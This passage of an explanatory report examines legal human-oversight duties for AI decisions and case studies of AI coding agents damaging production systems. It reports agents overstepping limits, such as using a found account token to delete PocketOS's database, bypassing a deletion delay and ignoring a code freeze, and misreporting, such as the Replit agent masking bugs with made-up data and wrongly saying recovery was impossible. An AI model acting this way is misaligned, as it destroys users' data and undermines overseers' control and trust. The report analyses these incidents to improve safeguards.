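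Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Health data has tighter conditions. A European version of Utah's pilot would therefore need more than a high accuracy rate.

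A decision can still fall under Article 22 if a person only clicks "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant credit. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision if staff almost always follow it.

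Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide eligibility for public benefits. An ordinary refund agent is not classed as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

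These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so the delay does not permit a lender to automate refusals.

Neither law sets a minimum catch rate or review time, but a company's records can show whether its reviewers meet the standard. Suppose a lender gives one employee 400 proposed refusals to review in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, without breaks, to read the application, check the model's reasons and look for missing facts. If the employee also cannot see the applicant's documents, or needs a manager's permission to disagree, the lender would struggle to show that a person made the decision.

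## What do incidents show about where the criteria fail?

Experiments usually test one check at a time, but when an agent damages a live system, several checks have normally failed together. Incidents can therefore reveal gaps between checks that look sound individually. In the three best-known cases, an agent deleted something in *production*, the live systems that customers use. In two of them, the companies involved dispute part of the account.

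### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes four steps:

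1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete request. The volume held the production database.

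The deletion took nine seconds. The recent backups disappeared too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Many accounts end before the database was recovered, because Crane published his about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway later recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also notes the recovery.

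Crane and Railway disagree about two things, but they agree on the most important facts. The agent found the token, the token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's programming interface (which other software uses to send it requests) deleted the volume at once without requiring confirmation.

Accounts differ on whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. He concedes that setup did not make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required. But these tokens mostly limit where someone can act, not what they can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access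 to production, so even a narrower token might have been able to delete the production volume.

Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups, though both could be accurate. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that separate copies Railway keeps offsite for disasters survived. Those copies did not help PocketOS on Saturday, because Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

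In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, this deletion was therefore "hard to recover" rather than irreversible. Their policy is to ask a person before every action in that class. The rental firms still lost a weekend, so a company that treats a recoverable action as harmless will underestimate *H*, the harm if it goes wrong.

Railway already had a suitable safeguard in its dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume. The agent bypassed this delay by sending its request through the API. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

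The delay is a better defence than typed confirmation, one option Crane suggested, because an agent could type the volume's name as easily as a person could. A delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and a company is likely to notice a missing production database within 48 hours. The fix is still narrow, because an agent with the database's own password could empty its tables without deleting the volume.

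### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented this as a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

The model's reply is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake will give a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action, and The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of such details. The delete request is much better evidence because Crane and Railway both published it.

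One rule the agent quoted in its reply forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. A person would probably have understood that the rule was meant to prevent other destructive actions too. A company cannot list every destructive command in advance, so if it relies on written rules, it has to hope that the model will understand this too.

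It is unclear whether anyone had a chance to approve the request. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes safeguards against destructive commands, but Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the request contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers identifying the volume, with nothing to show that the volume was in production.

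### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times report (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS coding agent, make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the disruption lasted 13 hours.

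Amazon confirmed the disruption but blamed it on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption was brief, affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the authorisation prompt failed to stop it. The engineer may have approved the action, or may have let Kiro run without prompts. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the second possibility, but Amazon has not confirmed which happened.

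Employees said that a second person would normally approve such changes, but that nobody had required that approval in this case. They also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Kiro could therefore change production without a second person's approval if the engineer operating it could.

Amazon has a point when it says that the same thing could happen with any tool or a manual action, since a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But the role determined only what was possible, not whether an experienced engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment, which affects *p*, the chance that an action is wrong. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. This is sensible under either explanation, because it applies to both people and agents.

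The Financial Times reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The public evidence therefore supports one AWS outage and a second incident with very little known about it.

### The reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that left shoppers unable to check out for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a recent "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

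Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. It also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

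Both sides could be right if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it. No public evidence shows that the rule took effect, so nobody can use it to test whether senior sign-off works. The rule is also separate from the peer review at AWS, which Amazon confirms and which applies whether or not AI helped with the change.

The one incident that Amazon links to AI shows how a rule requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes could miss an error that came from AI. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool changed nothing itself. If the engineer made the change by hand, it might not have counted as AI-assisted. Even if a senior engineer had reviewed it, they would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should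 have. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect at first would have helped, wherever the advice came from.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with it in July 2025 and posted about his progress on X. He complained that the agent was hiding bugs with made-up data, and later declared a code freeze, telling it to change nothing more without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

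Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but the agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than the PocketOS confession. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

Lemkin's code freeze was only a chat message, which did not block changes. He later complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it. The agent could also write to the live database while it was developing the app.

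Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. He said the company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and on giving the agent better access to Replit's documentation. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. The planning mode would let software enforce a user's request not to change anything. Better access to the documentation might prevent some mistakes, but only if the agent reads and follows it.

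Nine months later, PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent still reached production because the same token worked in both. Separate environments protect production only if their credentials are separate as well as their data.

### Three later cases with weaker evidence

In July 2026, a Russian security news site reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database it mistook for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Antipov treats the incident as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions. The report fits the pattern of the better-known cases, but one news article is thin evidence.

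A case from September is more specific but no better documented. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it came across junctions, which are Windows links to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery, and commenters criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

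SC Media UK relied on TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the two articles amount to one source. The mechanism is believable, since an ordinary clean-up script can make the same mistake. If the account is accurate, a person asked to approve the command might well have seen only a request to clear a test folder. The developer could have made the deletion much less serious by keeping a copy of the project on another machine.

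In a case from October, it was unclear whether an AI agent was involved. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about *The Challenge*, a reality series due to start the following month. The newspaper's sources said the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole season. TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

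TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026). The premiere moved to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. Unless Aftonbladet's sources produce more evidence, this case should not count as damage by an agent. It is still a good example of a broken backup that went unnoticed until it was needed.

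### Which gate should have held

The table leaves out the three later cases, because too little is known about their safeguards.

| What went wrong | Gate that should have stopped it | Did it exist? | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions (PocketOS) | A token that could only manage domains | Apparently not | The agent found a token for the whole account |
| Inherited permissions (Kiro) | A second engineer's approval | Normally, according to employees | The engineer could make changes alone, and Kiro had the same permissions |
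| Instructions used as controls (Replit) | A lock on changes during the freeze | No | The freeze was only a message to the agent |
| Instructions used as controls (PocketOS) | A delay before any deletion | Only in Railway's dashboard | The agent used a different route |
| Production mistaken for test (PocketOS) | Separate credentials for staging | No | The token worked in both environments |
| Backups within reach (PocketOS) | A copy that the token could not delete | Yes, offsite | The copy survived, but Railway could not confirm for more than 30 hours that recovery was possible |
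| Approval without understanding (Amazon's retail site) | An engineer who checks the advice | Yes | The engineer trusted advice from an outdated wiki |

The row on mistaking production for test is tentative because it assumes that the PocketOS agent's explanation was right. The last row is also tentative because it is based on a single sentence from Amazon. The experiment with 1,053 testers and Vercel's redirect incident are stronger evidence of the same problem.

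In most of these cases, the usual rules about consequences would have given the right answer. AWS's published tiers, for example, would require approval for deleting a production database, but nobody had applied the rule at the point where the deletion happened. The PocketOS agent's work looked safer than it was because the agent was working on a staging task, its token was meant for domains, and Railway had a deletion delay, which applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

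OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A delay in the storage system applies to requests from a dashboard, a script or an agent, while an approval prompt in the coding tool applies only to requests that pass through that tool, and only if the user has left the prompt on.

The incidents also show that an agent may use access nobody meant it to have. Crane had not given the agent the domain token, but the agent could read the file that contained it. The refund shop would have the same problem if its agent, limited to $500 per refund, could open a file with the finance team's payment password. A company reviewing an agent's permissions should list every credential the agent can read, as well as those it needs.

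A confidence threshold would probably not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the agent had misidentified the volume as part of staging, it could still have rated the deletion as harmless with high confidence. The threshold would have helped only if the agent's confidence rating had reflected that it was guessing. A fixed rule that checks which environment a volume belongs to does not depend on that rating.

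### Counting incidents

The largest public count comes from Cyera, a data-security company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

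Cyera has a commercial interest in a high number. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promoted the launch of its Agent Guardian product. This does not make the count wrong, but there are several reasons to treat it as rough:

- The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. They add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344.
- The cases include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a trading agent that lost money, so the count is not limited to agents working on company systems.
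- Three incidents involved bills of exactly $47,000 from agents stuck in loops. They may be separate, but the identical amount raises the possibility that some are retellings of the same event.
- The report says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, a month after Railway had announced a full recovery.

The last error probably arises because incident databases often preserve early news reports and may not receive corrections. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) copies an article written before the recovery and gives the wrong date for the deletion. An AI-generated entry in an OECD tracker, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". Researchers who count such entries without checking later reports will be relying on the first version of each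 story.

The true number of incidents could also be much higher. Halamish and Tokarev think that companies rarely disclose leaked passwords or excessive permissions, and some never notice them. Their largest specific category is deletion and destroyed code, with 65 incidents, while silent errors such as made-up records account for 23. These counts don't show that deletion is more common, because a false record may go unnoticed for years, whereas people notice a missing database within minutes.

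### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

Nobody knows how many actions agents took without causing harm. If the 65 deletions came from 100 million commands that could have deleted something important, the rate would be about one in 1.5 million. If they came from 10 billion, it would be about one in 154 million. With a loss of $1 million per deletion, a perfect review would be worth 65 cents per command in the first case and less than one cent in the second. The best policy could therefore be completely different for the same incident count.

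The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents. If incidents rose tenfold while actions rose twentyfold, the risk per action would have halved. Journalists have also become more interested in the subject, so several outlets may now report a deletion that none would have covered in early 2025.

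News reports also favour dramatic cases, such as an agent that deletes a production database in nine seconds and then writes a confession, over minor ones, such as an agent that deletes the wrong test file and restores it. Near misses, such as those that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, usually become public only if a company chooses to publish them.

This selection also makes safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a destructive action. A written instruction stops 900 of them, permissions stop another 90, and the remaining ten become incidents. Every incident report will describe a failed instruction, even though the instruction stopped 90% of the attempts. The reports show that an instruction is not a guarantee, which is enough reason not to rely on one alone for a production database, but they don't show how often instructions work or whether permissions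 work better.

Vercel's test of unreviewed code covered only low-risk changes at one company, but Vercel knew the total number of changes, which was 671. A company can use that kind of record to estimate how often something goes wrong, and use incidents to look for possible failures that its own tests have not covered.

### People cause the same outages

Engineers accidentally deleted production databases long before they had AI agents. In January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab meant to clear a directory on a standby database server but ran the command on the live one. GitLab then discovered that several of its backup methods, which it had not tested, had not been working. It restored the database from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since.

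The largest recent AWS outage, in October 2025, lasted 15 hours and took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon traced it to a fault in conventional automation, not an agent. By contrast, the Kiro incident affected one billing tool in one region.

Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but has not published figures that would let anyone check. Even Quinn (2026), who mocks the company for blaming its engineers in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, doubts that its outages are unusually frequent or severe. Other changes could also have contributed to the outages. Some engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, but Amazon disputes this.

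The incidents do not show that agents are more dangerous than engineers, because that would require comparing how many harmful changes each makes when doing similar work with similar permissions. They do suggest that agents cause damage in somewhat different ways. An engineer with a credential problem in staging would probably not search unrelated files for another token and try it on a storage volume. An agent can also delete tens of thousands of files before anyone can interrupt it.

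A company can collect the missing figures for its own systems by logging every request to delete or overwrite production data, whether from a person or an agent, and recording whether the request went through, a gate blocked it or someone later undid it. The log would include the uneventful requests that never make the news. It would also show whether each gate is stopping harmful actions or has never received any.
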